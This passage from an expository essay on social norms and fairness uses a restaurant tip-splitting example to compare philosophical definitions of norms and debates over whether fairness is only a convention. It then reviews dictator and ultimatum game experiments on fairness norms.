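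This verdict depends on how many people make a "significant proportion". A worker who thinks that 12 colleagues favour equal shares and seven favour splitting by hours believes that most favour equal shares. If seven of the 20 are a significant proportion, that worker may also know that a significant proportion favour hours. If enough of the 17 know this, the restaurant has a norm of splitting by hours that nobody has ever followed. To conclude that it has no norm, we must assume either that a significant proportion means more than half or that the 17 think hardly anyone favours hours.

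We must also assume that people's reactions match their opinions. A worker who thinks a split by hours is fairer might still resent a colleague who simply took £80 from the pot. Resentment is a normative attitude too. If most of the staff would feel it and knew this about each other, they could have a norm of equal shares after all.

| Definition | What the restaurant has | What the verdict assumes |
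|---|---|---|
| Lewis | A convention of equal shares | The staff care more about having a settled method than about which one it is; avoiding a row is worth more than £20 to full-shift workers; all of this is common knowledge |
| Bicchieri | A social norm of equal shares | The 17 think their colleagues believe that people ought to take equal shares; enough of the staff take them because of what they expect of each other |
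| Brennan and colleagues | No norm | A significant proportion is more than half, or the 17 think hardly anyone favours hours; people's reactions match their private opinions |

### What the staff are wrong about

If asked, the 17 would probably say that the restaurant's norm is to take equal shares. This is the perceived norm, the one members believe the group has. Philosophers who agree about every worker's opinions and behaviour can still disagree about whether it is also the norm in force, the one the group actually has.

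If private attitudes make the norm, the 17 are wrong that equal shares are the norm, because they think their colleagues support equal shares and their colleagues don't. On Bicchieri's definition, the same false belief helps to make equal shares the norm, so the 17 are right about the norm even though they are wrong about their colleagues' opinions. Telling them the truth about their colleagues would then remove one of the beliefs on which the norm depends, and might end the norm, rather than correct their view of it.

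People can still be wrong about a norm on Bicchieri's definition, but the mistake is different. Suppose a new waiter asks each colleague in confidence which split is fair, hears 18 of them say hours, and concludes that the norm is to split by hours. The waiter knows every colleague's opinion but is still wrong about the norm, because it depends on what each colleague thinks the others favour. A mistake about the norm is now a false third-order belief, about what colleagues believe other colleagues think, rather than a false second-order belief about what colleagues think.

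A whole staff can make this mistake. Suppose the manager surveys everyone about tips and leaves the results on the office desk, where each of the 17 reads them alone. Each learns that most people favour hours but assumes that nobody else knows. They all suppose their colleagues still think that most people want equal shares, so they go on taking £60 to avoid upsetting them. By the definition in *Diagnosing Norms*, the norm has lost its support, because hardly anyone now believes that most colleagues think equal shares right. But everyone thinks the others still believe this, so they may think the norm is still in force.

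Under the 2006 version of the definition, however, the norm might still exist after the workers read the survey. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that version, people need only believe that enough others expect them to conform, and each worker may still believe this.

In a footnote to *What are social norms?* (2026), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann object that accounts based on beliefs about attitudes, rather than on the attitudes themselves, confuse whether a norm exists with whether people believe it exists. They grant that an apparent norm can have the same powerful consequences as a real one.

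Bicchieri would probably not accept the distinction. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) compares a norm with a broken chair. If everyone on earth but one person vanished, the chair would still exist but norms would not, because norms need people who collectively believe that they exist. This shows that norms depend on minds, but not that they depend on beliefs about other people, since everyone's private opinions about fairness would vanish too. A better reason for Bicchieri's view is that beliefs about other people explain what the staff do. The 17 take £60 and keep quiet because of what they believe about their colleagues, and they would do the same whatever those colleagues privately thought.

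### Swimming pools and secret desires

*Explaining Norms* tests rival definitions with imagined societies, two of which Gaus describes. In one, the Moldovans all judge that nobody should urinate in a public pool. They know that the others agree, they disapprove of anyone who does it, and they feel guilty when they do it themselves. But they all do it, and each mistakenly thinks that the others don't. Brennan and colleagues say that the Moldovans have a norm even though nobody obeys it, so obedience cannot be part of the definition of a norm.

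The swimmers have no convention under Lewis's definition, because nobody conforms. Bicchieri's definition is harder to apply. The swimmers have both expectations, since they believe that the others obey the rule and that the others think people ought to. But *Diagnosing Norms* treats a preference as a disposition to choose, and the swimmers choose to urinate despite having both expectations. Read strictly, then, the definition implies that they have no social norm. The footnote about unfollowed norms does not change this, because it concerns people whose expectations are not met. Bicchieri could reply that the swimmers would obey if others could see them urinating, so they do have the conditional preference, but only for situations in which someone might notice. This reply seems reasonable, though it makes the norm narrower than the one the swimmers believe in.

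The other imagined society is meant as a direct counterexample to Bicchieri. Everyone in it follows a norm but secretly desires not to, so nobody really desires to follow it. If a norm requires a desire to conform, this society has no norm, although it plainly seems to have one.

Bicchieri answers this well in *Diagnosing Norms* by distinguishing preferring something from liking it. In her example, someone adores chocolate but is allergic to it, so they choose vanilla. They like chocolate more but, all things considered, prefer vanilla. In the same way, people who secretly want to break a norm but follow it anyway prefer to follow it. Many full-shift workers in the second restaurant, for example, would love to take £80 but take £60 every Saturday.

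Gaus objects to Brennan and colleagues' method of looking for a definition that matches what English speakers would call a norm, because a scientific model does not have to match ordinary usage. Gaus argues that if Bicchieri's model makes surprising predictions that experiments support, it is a good model even if it misses cases in which everyone is wrong about what everyone else does. This is persuasive as advice to people who want to predict behaviour, but it is less helpful for working out whether a group can be wrong about its own norms, because a definition that leaves out cases of universal error partly settles that question in advance.

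### How much people must know about each other

The definition in *Explaining Norms* requires a significant proportion of the group to know about each other's attitudes, but it doesn't require them to know that the others know. This is weaker than mutual knowledge, which requires every member of the group to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, mutual knowledge by itself implies nothing about what the members think the others know. For instance, every student might arrive for a class knowing that the instructor will be late, without knowing whether the others know. Lewis's definition requires common knowledge, which is far more demanding because everyone must also know that the others know, and so on.

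Once the 17 have read the survey on the manager's desk, 18 workers favour a split by hours and at least 17 know that most of the staff do. Both conditions in *Explaining Norms* now hold, so the restaurant has acquired a norm of splitting by hours, even though everyone still takes £60 and each of the 17 assumes that nobody else has seen the results.

This is awkward for Brennan and colleagues, who think the main function of norms is to make people accountable to one another. A full-shift worker who wanted to claim £80 would expect the others to see the claim as one person's greed. If someone did claim it, the others might all privately agree and still say nothing. People can hardly hold each other to a principle if each thinks that nobody else knows it has support.

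If the manager read the results aloud at a staff meeting, everyone would hear them and see the others hearing them. The support for hours would then be common knowledge, or close to it, and a worker could appeal to it openly. So there is a good case for requiring more than Brennan and colleagues do.

Requiring full common knowledge is harder to justify. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have both argued against that part of Lewis's definition. A staff of 20 can get common knowledge by meeting in one room, but the people who use a city's escalators will never all meet, so requiring common knowledge might imply that they have almost no norms. Requiring only that people know that the others know would deal with the survey on the desk. One could then invent a case in which everyone knows that the others know but thinks that the others don't realise this. Such cases become less plausible with each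 added level, because people seldom think that far about what others know.

### Norms made by communication

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that communication, rather than attitudes or behaviour, makes a norm. On their account, a social norm arises when enough members of a group communicate to enough others that they want something to be obligatory. They can do this by speaking, nodding, criticising offenders or complying, and sometimes by keeping silent. On the London Underground, for example, people stand on the right of the escalators, and locals tut at anyone who blocks the left.

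Dietrich and Spiekermann's main argument compares norms with promises and contracts. A promise exists because someone made it, even if that person never intended to keep it. They think a group likewise has to make its norms through what people do. They imagine a group whose members all dream, independently, that the others expect a certain behaviour. The members wake up believing that the others have this expectation, come to share it and start to behave accordingly. On many attitude-based accounts, the group now has a norm, but Dietrich and Spiekermann say it has only the illusion of one, because nobody has communicated anything.

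In the second restaurant, the staff have created a norm of equal shares if taking £60 without complaint signals to the others that a worker wants equal shares to be obligatory, but not if it signals only that the worker wants to go home. Which of these it signals depends on the context, and the account gives no general rule for deciding.

Dietrich and Spiekermann also consider two stricter versions. If people must be truthful in what they communicate, the staff have no norm of equal shares, because 18 of them don't really want one. If the others need only believe what people communicate, the staff do have one, because 17 of them believe it. So even an account based on communication has to choose between private attitudes and beliefs about them. Dietrich and Spiekermann lean towards the original version, which requires neither truthfulness nor belief, because a signature makes a contract whatever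 the signer secretly wanted.

### People who are fair whatever others do

All these definitions concern norms that a group shares, but some people hold themselves to a standard whatever the group does. Gaus calls such a standard a personal norm and complains that *Explaining Norms* leaves it out. Shaun Nichols has suggested that even the norm of dividing things equally may be personal, meaning that people favour equal splits without believing that others favour them or will make them.

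*Diagnosing Norms* allows that fairness can be a social norm for some people and a deeply held moral norm for others. One way to tell the difference is to listen to how people excuse themselves. Suppose a short-shift worker in the second restaurant thinks only a split by hours is fair. If that worker puts £30 of the £60 back in the pot every Saturday, whatever the others do or think, the norm is personal. A worker who agrees but keeps the £60, and excuses this by saying that everyone else does too, is treating fairness as conditional on what other people do.

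## How fairness differs from welfare, and whether it is only a convention

The worker who puts £30 back in the pot every Saturday thinks equal shares are unfair, regardless of what the staff accept. If fairness is only a convention, this worker can be right only about what some group accepts. If fairness is more than a convention, the worker could be right even if the other 19 sincerely disagreed. Welfare, meaning how well a person's life is going, is a useful starting point because hardly anyone thinks it is a convention.

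### Fairness norms and one person's welfare

Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of pain, while desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Others think it consists of goods such as health, knowledge and friendship, which benefit people even if they don't want them. On all these theories, welfare differs from a fairness norm in four ways.

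One difference between fairness and welfare is whose attitudes matter. Suppose a kitchen porter has a slipped disc but jokes through every shift, so the other 19 staff think the porter is content. Their opinion does not reduce the porter's pain. Even on a desire theory, the porter's welfare depends on the porter's own attitudes rather than the group's. A rule for sharing tips depends on the group's attitudes, so the porter's opinion alone does not settle it.

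Everyone can also be wrong at once about a person's welfare. Suppose a cook has a slight cough that all 20 staff, including the cook, think is harmless, but smoke from the grill is damaging the cook's lungs and will make the next ten years miserable. They are all wrong about whether the job is good for the cook. But if Thomasson's principle is true, they cannot all be wrong in thinking that splits by hours are fair here.

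A shared change of opinion can change a fairness rule, but it does not by itself relieve pain. If the staff all come to accept equal shares on Monday instead of shares based on hours, the rule on Tuesday is equal shares. If they also agree on Monday that the porter's back is better, it still hurts on Tuesday. Their opinion could make the pain worse, for example if they leave the porter to carry the heavy crates, but the lifting would cause the added pain.

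Fairness norms can vary between groups that differ only in what they accept. Two restaurants on the same street could have identical shifts, takings and staff, but one could accept shares based on hours while the other accepts equal shares. A full-shift worker who takes £80 of Saturday's £1,200 follows the rule in one restaurant and takes £20 too much in the other. But two porters with the same injuries, feelings, wants and friendships cannot differ in welfare merely because their colleagues disagree about how they are doing. Even if other people's respect is itself good for a person, the porter benefits from the colleagues' opinion of the porter, not from their opinion of the porter's welfare.

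### Which comes first, the judgement or the fact

People's judgements can match the facts perfectly without creating them. The standard illustration comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* uses it to introduce the problem. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it. Euthyphro thinks it is pious because the gods love it, while Socrates thinks they love it because it is pious. One can likewise ask whether people judge a split of tips fair because it is fair, or whether their judgement makes it fair.

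A response-dependent property is one that something has partly because of how people respond to it. According to Pettit's *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005), Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989 for concepts like red. Something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions, and people can know this just by understanding the concept. They can still make mistakes about colour, for example in bad light.

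Philosophers explain this link between redness and looking red in two ways. Johnston explored the idea that redness is a tendency to look red. This makes it hard to say that a tomato looks red because it is red, since looking red would only be the tendency showing itself. Pettit prefers to say that "red" refers to a physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light, and does so because that is the property that makes things look red to people. On a similar view of fairness, people's reactions might determine which feature of a split "fair" refers to, perhaps proportion to work done, but whether a split has that feature would not depend on those reactions.

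Crispin Wright devised a more exact test. For colour, it starts from this statement:

If conditions are good, then (x is red ↔ a suitable observer judges that x is red).

The condition comes first because of cases like a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. If someone turns on the light to see its colour, it turns green. Wright's statement therefore covers only the colour that things have when conditions are good. Wright then asks whether the observer's judgement determines the colour or merely detects it, and says that it determines the colour only if the statement meets four requirements:

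- People can know that it is true just by understanding the concept.
- It describes good conditions in some detail, and does not define them as whatever it takes to get the answer right.
- The description does not assume any facts about which things are red.
- Nothing else explains better why the statement meets the other three requirements.

Wright thinks colour passes. Squareness fails, because measuring a tile's sides and angles is a better test than looking at it, and people know only from experience that the two usually agree. Pain meets the first three requirements but not the last. A porter who understands what pain is will judge "I am in pain" exactly when it is true, but only because the porter feels the pain directly, so the pain comes before the judgement.

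Moral judgements fail for another reason. Wright's example is the judgement that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. A suitable judge must know Jones's motives and the likely consequences, reason carefully, and have the right moral principles, since a careful and well-informed judge with bad principles could still get it wrong. Requiring the right principles assumes some of the moral facts that the judgement was supposed to determine, and it comes close to defining a good judge as one who gets the answer right. The same problem arises with tips. Two people may know exactly how many hours everyone worked and still disagree about whether £60 each is fair, and we must already know something about fairness to say whose judgement counts.

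This proves only that fairness isn't like colour, not that it is independent of judgement. Wright did not think moral qualities were like shapes either, partly because nobody has explained how people could detect moral qualities.

Whether something is fair by a group's own rule seems to depend on how the group actually responds. *Acceptance-dependence* (Hindriks, 2006) argues that social concepts depend on actual responses in this way, whereas colour depends on how normal observers would respond. A tomato nobody ever sees can be red, but a song is popular in a group only if many of its members actually like it. In a game where the referee's call decides whether there is a goal, a bribed referee who calls one without believing in it still changes the score. Hindriks considers such concepts less objective than colour. If a new restaurant's staff have never thought about tips, they have to settle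 on a rule, because they cannot discover theirs by asking how they would react in ideal conditions.

### The case that fairness is a convention

Some philosophers think there is no fairness beyond rules of this kind. Hume gave the classic argument in 1740 in *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. People are selfish and only partly generous, and their possessions are scarce and easy to take. Each person sees that they benefit from leaving other people's goods alone, as long as the others do the same. Once they have made this clear to one another, they begin to act on it without promising anything, just as two people can row a boat together without exchanging promises. The rule grows stronger as people see how much trouble breaking it causes.

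Hume says that the ideas of justice and injustice arise only after this convention, and that nobody can understand property, rights or obligations without it. If so, nobody could steal anything before the convention existed, because nothing yet belonged to anyone. Hume supports this by describing conditions in which justice would be pointless. People don't divide up the air, because there is plenty of it, and a staff whose pot of tips refilled itself would not need a rule for splitting it. Close friends also often share what they have without keeping accounts.

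Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore later developed Hume's idea using game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices. Sugden, an economist, described an unwritten rule in a Yorkshire fishing village, where the first person on a stretch of shore after a storm could pile up driftwood and claim it by putting two stones on top. He argued that such rules can spread without anyone designing them, because each person does best to follow them once most others do, and that people then come to resent anyone who breaks them. Binmore argued in *Natural Justice* (2005) that fairness norms evolved because they let people choose one of many workable arrangements without fighting over it. He rejects any moral standard independent of human biology and culture.

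The theory has the advantage of explaining why groups have different rules, and it needs no special faculty for detecting fairness, since people learn conventions by living with others who follow them. It could also explain why some disagreements last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), people who have absorbed different norms may keep disagreeing about what counts as a fair division even when they agree on the other facts and reason without error. Some philosophers take this as evidence against independent moral facts, although it is hard to show that any real disagreement meets those conditions.

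A theory of how fairness norms arise leaves open whether a division could be unfair for reasons other than breaking those norms. Hume separates the question of how people set up the rules of justice from the question of why they think it virtuous to follow them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, he thought that moral evaluation relies heavily on sympathy, the capacity to share other people's feelings. Someone who sympathised with the people a convention hurt could presumably condemn it.

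### Rules that everyone accepts and that still seem unfair

Suppose a staff of ten men and ten women all accept that a woman's share of the tips should be half a man's. From a £1,200 pot, each man takes £80 and each woman £40. The women grew up thinking this was proper and do not resent it. By Thomasson's principle, the split is fair among this staff. Most readers will still think it unfair, even knowing that the women agreed.

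People sometimes accept rules that harm them. Valentini, in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, mentions South Asian women who support norms requiring them to put their husbands' and sons' nutrition before their own. Several commentators think oppression has coerced this support. Even if they are right that the women do not agree freely, the women still accept the norms in the sense that Thomasson's principle needs.

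Simon Blackburn makes the general point with an example quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, that would not make it permissible. In his words, "it just means that everybody has deteriorated".

A conventionalist could borrow a reply from the theory of colour. If everyone's eyes changed overnight so that grass looked red, many philosophers would say it was still green, because "green" refers to how things look to people as they actually are now. In the same way, "fair" might refer to the conventions we have now, so that a future society could not make slavery fair by accepting it. This deals with Blackburn's example, but it makes our present conventions the standard for everyone. The staff who give women half shares could use the same reply to conclude that half shares would be fair everywhere.

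Seumas Miller raises a similar objection to Searle. In *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, Miller (2005) argues that on Searle's account, rights exist only because people collectively accept them. A society that never respected human rights would then have no human rights to respect, and there would be no basis for criticising its practices. Miller asks whether Aboriginal Australians would lack a moral right to ancient artefacts from their own culture if the larger Australian community did not accept that right. He thinks they could still have the right, though he grants that whether people respect it may well depend on the community's attitude. Searle could reply that his theory covers only institutional rights, such as the right to spend a banknote. But then the theory would not apply to moral rights, so it would not show that fairness is only a convention.

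Reformers pose another problem. If "unfair" meant "against our rule", someone who told the staff that half shares were unfair would be saying something false. Yet this person would not be mistaken about what the staff accept, and probably could not stop thinking about it.

Conventionalists might answer that the reformer is proposing a new rule, or appealing to another rule the staff already accept, such as that people who do the same work should get the same pay. Reformers often do appeal to accepted rules, but the second answer doesn't help conventionalists if the staff have no such rule.

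Both answers also have trouble explaining what happens if the reformer succeeds. The staff would probably say that the women's half shares had been unfair for years, not just since the staff changed their minds, and might decide to pay back the difference. A proposal for a new rule gives nobody a reason to repay what people lost under the old one. A relativist like Harman can say that the old split violated the conventions the staff have now, but this does not explain why the women had a complaint at the time.

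### Do people tell moral rules from conventions?

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and others found that children seem to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones at an early age. Researchers typically describe someone breaking a rule and ask a child whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it or the school had no such rule. A child may say that wearing pyjamas to school would then be fine but hitting someone would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral rules on this account concern harm, welfare, justice and rights, and people judge them to apply generally, not just locally, and regardless of what any authority says.

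Critics dispute how neatly these features go together and how universal the pattern is. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) asked people about an officer who whips a drunken sailor. They were much more willing to accept the whipping if it took place 300 years ago, when it was normal practice, than if it took place today, although the sailor suffers either way. Other critics argue that people make the moral/conventional distinction only in certain cultures. Edouard Machery suggests that setting some norms apart as moral is a fairly recent invention of particular cultures.

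Rules for splitting tips have features of both moral rules and conventions. They concern justice, because they determine who gets the money, and that should make them moral rules. But most people would probably say that, as with a dress code, another restaurant could have a different rule and the staff could change theirs at the next meeting. Yet taking £20 too much wrongs the other staff in a way that wearing the wrong shirt does not.

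These studies are evidence about how people think, and only indirectly about fairness itself. Even if some societies do not distinguish what is unfair from what is against the rules, the two may still differ, just as whales were mammals when people classed them as fish.

### Does "fair" have two senses?

One could try to end the dispute by saying that "fair" sometimes means "according to the group's rule" and sometimes "morally justified". Conventionalists would then be right about the first sense and their critics about the second. People can say "it's fair by our rules, but it isn't really fair" without contradicting themselves, which supports the distinction.

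However, people who argue about fairness seem to use the word in the same sense. Suppose a customer says the women's £40 is unfair, and one of the women replies that it's fair because they all agreed to it. The customer and the waitress seem to disagree about whether the staff's agreement is a good enough reason to think the split morally fair. If the customer meant "unjust" and the waitress meant "according to our rule", both could be right, and they would have nothing to argue about.

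What a group accepts can affect what is morally fair, even if other things affect it too. Suppose it is morally acceptable to divide tips either equally or by hours worked, and a staff has sincerely settled on equal shares. A full-shift worker who quietly takes £80, the larger share they would get by hours, treats the others unfairly in the moral sense, but would not have done so if the staff had settled on hours.

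Philosophers disagree about how acceptance could have this effect. *Collective Acceptance and the Is-Ought Argument* (Hindriks 2012) reconstructs Searle's argument that one can derive what someone ought to do from purely factual statements. Hindriks finds that the argument is valid but works only if collective acceptance can create obligations without any moral principle. Hindriks thinks Searle's account of acceptance gives this assumption too little support, but that critics have not yet properly answered Margaret Gilbert's arguments for it.

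### Valentini on when accepted norms bind

In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, Laura Valentini (2024) takes it for granted that accepting a norm, such as the rules of a slave society, does not make it morally valid. She asks when, if ever, people's acceptance of a norm gives anyone a moral duty to follow it, and thinks that answering this requires a moral principle.

On what Valentini calls the deflationary view, people's acceptance of a norm never by itself obliges anyone to follow it. People should follow some norms, but only because breaking them would be dangerous, disappoint legitimate expectations or take unfair advantage of others. Valentini objects with an example. While you are away from your campsite for the day, a stranger cooks lunch in the pot you left outside your tent, then cleans it and puts it back. The stranger has done no damage and you never notice, but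 using the pot without asking still seems slightly wrong. A convention that allowed harmless borrowing would have been just as morally acceptable, so only the convention people actually have can explain why the stranger should have asked.

Another of Valentini's examples is weaker. Her German father-in-law stopped at a red light late at night with nobody else in sight. Valentini expects many Germans to say he did the right thing and most southern Italians to say he could have driven on.

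Valentini's own explanation is that people should respect one another's commitments, or intentions held firmly enough to guide their lives. A norm exists partly because people are committed to treating it as a standard for everyone, so breaking it fails to respect their commitments. This creates a duty to follow the norm only if the commitments are authentic and morally permissible and respecting them is not too burdensome. Other considerations can outweigh that duty. Valentini suggests testing authenticity by asking whether people would still support the norm on reflection, leaving aside any penalties for breaking it.

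This explains why taking £80 from an equal pool wrongs colleagues who are sincerely committed to equal shares, and why nobody has to respect the rule that gives women half shares. A commitment to that rule is impermissible because it denies the women's equal status, and the women might not support the rule on reflection. A group's acceptance can therefore settle which of several permissible rules its members should follow, but it cannot make an impermissible rule permissible.

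Adams, in *Moralism and Realism*, objects that Valentini looks for a general obligation behind every specific one, as if people could have a duty not to jump queues in England only because they already had some broader duty. Nieswandt, in *Must I Honor Your Convictions*, fears that the view ends up empty. Valentini does leave a great deal open by requiring that commitments be permissible while letting readers supply their own account of what is permissible. The worker who puts £30 back every Saturday thinks that only a split by hours is fair, and so might deny that a commitment to equal shares is permissible, and Valentini's principle cannot show that this worker is wrong.

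In that worker's restaurant, everyone takes £60, but 18 of the 20 staff privately favour shares based on hours. Valentini counts people as accepting a norm only if they believe in it themselves. If they conform only because they wrongly think others believe in it, the norm is in some sense an illusion. At most two of the staff sincerely believe in equal shares, so the principle has the surprising consequence that a full-shift worker who took £80 would show hardly anyone the disrespect Valentini has in mind. Taking the £80 might still be wrong, because it would cost each of the others about £1 that they had good reason to expect.

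## What experiments show about fairness and shared expectations

Researchers who study a real group have to find out what its members think is fair, what they expect of one another and what they do, whereas a philosopher can suppose that 18 of a restaurant's 20 staff privately favour splitting tips by hours. To find these things out, economists mostly use two games that people play for real money.

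In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum such as $10. The dictator can give any part of it to an anonymous second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide the money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything.

If people cared only about money, dictators would give nothing, responders would accept any positive amount, and proposers would offer as little as possible. But dictators typically give away 20 to 25% of the money (Krupka and Weber, *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, 2013). In the ultimatum game, proposers offer 40 to 50% on average, and responders reject offers below 20% about half the time (Bicchieri and Chavez, *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, 2013). Fear of rejection alone may explain why a proposer offers half, but it can't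 explain why dictators give, since their recipients can't reject the split.

### Krupka and Weber's model of a norm

Krupka and Weber set out to measure social norms separately from behaviour, because inferring a sharing norm from the fact that people share explains little about why they do it. They define a social norm as a population's collective perception of how appropriate different actions are, so a norm rates every available action, not only the right one. Turning up five minutes late, for example, is worse at a funeral than at a bar with friends.

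They assume that people care about both money and these ratings:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

- a is an action, such as giving the other player $3.
- π(a) is the money the person has after taking that action.
- V is the value the person puts on that money, which rises with the amount.
- N(a) is the group's shared rating of the action, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).
- γ is how much the person cares about the norm. It is zero or more.
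- u(a) is the action's overall value to the person.

Someone whose γ is zero always takes the most money. Anyone else may choose differently in two situations with the same payoffs if the ratings differ.

To test this, Krupka and Weber compared two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other player with nothing. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same 11 outcomes, but a dictator who wants to end up with $8 must give $2 in the standard game and take $3 in the bully game.

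They measured N by asking 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan to read about one version and rate each action. They scored the four possible ratings, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Raters earned an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in their session. This made rating a coordination game, in which people do best by giving the answer they expect others to give. If the raters shared a norm, it would be an obvious thing to coordinate on.

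| Dictator ends up with | Mean rating, standard game | Mean rating, bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

In both versions, raters thought equal shares most appropriate and keeping everything least appropriate. But they judged taking money more harshly than failing to give it, even when both led to the same final split.

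Krupka and Weber predicted from these ratings that more dictators would split equally in the bully game, because every selfish action there is rated further below the equal split. They also predicted that more of those who don't split equally would take everything, because taking $5 is rated only slightly worse than taking $4.

Both predictions held when 106 other students played as dictators, privately moving dollar bills between envelopes. Nine gave away more than half the money. Of the rest, 8 of 48 (17%) split it equally in the standard game and 18 of 49 (37%) in the bully game. Among dictators who kept more than half, 16 of 40 (40%) kept everything in the standard game and 16 of 31 (52%) in the bully game.

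### One choice in numbers

From these choices, Krupka and Weber estimated how much weight the dictators put on money and on the norm. Assuming that every dollar is worth the same, they got 0.656 per dollar and a γ of 1.858. A dictator who is deciding between all $10 and an equal split would then value the options as follows:

- Standard game, keep $10: 0.656 × 10 + 1.858 × (−0.80) = 5.07
- Standard game, give $5: 0.656 × 5 + 1.858 × 0.87 = 4.90
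- Bully game, take $5: 0.656 × 10 + 1.858 × (−0.90) = 4.89
- Bully game, take nothing: 0.656 × 5 + 1.858 × 0.93 = 5.01

By these weights, keeping everything is slightly better than splitting equally in the standard game and slightly worse in the bully game. The estimation method treats choices as partly random, so that people usually but not always choose the better option. For every 100 dictators who keep everything, the weights imply about 84 equal splits in the standard game, where the actual ratio was 50 to 100 (8 against 16), and about 113 in the bully game, where the actual ratio was 113 to 100 (18 against 16).

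The weights also imply that a typical player would give up $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. Krupka and Weber fitted the weights to these same choices, so a good fit is not surprising. More impressively, they got almost the same amount, $5.68, from an earlier experiment by Lazear and colleagues, although data from an experiment by List gave only $2.67.

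The experiment is good evidence that people's choices follow shared ratings of appropriateness, because one group rated the actions and a different group chose among them. But it can't show which attitudes motivated the dictators, since nobody asked them what they personally thought was fair. If most dictators privately thought that taking was worse than not giving, they may have been following their own consciences, and the raters' guesses would have predicted their choices just as well.

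### The same outcome, judged differently

In the experiment by Lazear and colleagues, dictators could decline to play and keep the $10, and the other player would never learn that there had been a game. With this option, average giving fell by about half. Krupka and Weber's raters scored the social appropriateness of declining this way at −0.07, compared with −0.82 for playing and keeping everything, although the other player gets nothing in either case.

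Ignorance can also serve as an excuse. Dana, Weber and Kuang had dictators choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. Taking the $6 would leave the other player with either $1 or $5, and dictators could click a button to find out which for free. Nearly half (44%) didn't click, and almost all of those took the $6. In a 2008 working paper by Krupka and Weber, raters gave an average score of −0.66 to taking the $6 while knowing that it left the other player with $1. They gave taking it without looking an average of 0.19, or mildly appropriate.

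### Misreading a norm and knowingly evading it

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether people who depart from a fairness norm have convinced themselves that it allows what they are doing or know that it doesn't. Bicchieri and Chavez discuss a 1996 experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser, in which players bargained over 100 chips. Each chip was worth 30 cents to the proposer and 10 cents to the responder. Splitting the chips equally would give the proposer $15 and the responder $5, whereas giving the responder 75 chips would give each player $7.50. When both players knew what the chips were worth, proposers offered slightly more than half of them, and responders rejected about half of the offers. When only the proposers knew, they still offered about half of the chips. Nobody asked them whether they sincerely thought equal chips fair or were taking advantage of the responders' ignorance.

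In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, 64 participants, 32 in each role, played ultimatum games over $10. Proposers could offer an equal split (5,5), keep $8 and offer $2 (8,2), or let a fair coin decide between the two. If responders accept either result, the coin flip gives the proposer $6.50 on average and the responder $3.50. Proposers therefore earn more if they can regard the coin flip as a fair way to choose.

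Everyone played three games, each with a different partner:

- With full information, responders knew about the coin and whether the proposer had used it.
- With private information, responders didn't know that the coin was an option.
- With limited information, responders knew about the coin but could not tell whether an offer came from it or directly from the proposer.

Before each game, participants said which options they thought fair and estimated how many others would agree. Bicchieri and Chavez could therefore compare people's personal normative beliefs with their beliefs about one another. The proposers chose as follows:

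| Information | (5,5) | (8,2) | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Private | 18 | 11 | 3 |
| Limited | 14 | 15 | 3 |

With full information, 81% of proposers called the coin fair, but only 52% of responders did. Proposers greatly overestimated responders' approval, guessing that 76% would call it fair, while responders guessed 46%. Of the 14 proposers who used the coin, 11 thought it fair. Bicchieri and Chavez call this norm manipulation, though the proposers seem to have been sincere. Since roles were assigned at random, being a proposer probably made people both more favourable to the coin and more confident that others agreed.

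Hardly anyone made the same mistake about (8,2). In every game, at least three-quarters of the people in each role called it unfair. Yet 15 proposers chose it in the limited-information game, where responders might blame the coin, compared with four in the full-information game. Eleven of the 15 had called it unfair, and on average the 15 expected only 21% of responders to call it fair. These proposers understood the norm but broke it when responders couldn't be sure they had, which Bicchieri and Chavez call norm evasion.

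The samples are small. The finding about evasion depends on 15 people, and a standard 95% confidence interval around 11 out of 15 runs from about 45% to 92%. Everyone also played the games in the same order, because other orders had confused people in trials. Proposers may therefore have grown more selfish because of practice rather than because they could hide. However, the pattern of offers was much like one Bicchieri and Chavez found in 2010.

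The experiment measured both kinds of belief but can't separate their effects very well. Proposers who thought (8,2) fair also tended to think that others considered it fair. These beliefs were so closely correlated that Bicchieri and Chavez combined them into one score. That score helped to predict offers with full and private information, but it doesn't show whether proposers were following their own opinions or what they took to be other people's.

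### Sincere disagreement about who deserves what

People's roles can affect what they think is fair even when they have nothing to gain from their own decision. In an experiment in *Egocentric Norm Adoption* (Neuber, 2021), groups were arranged in a circle and each divided points among the members of the next group, so nobody could affect their own payoff. In one task, they chose between equal shares and shares that reflected each person's contribution. People tended to favour the principle that would have benefited someone in their own role. Their guesses about what others would choose showed a similar bias, which suggests that they were mostly unaware of it.

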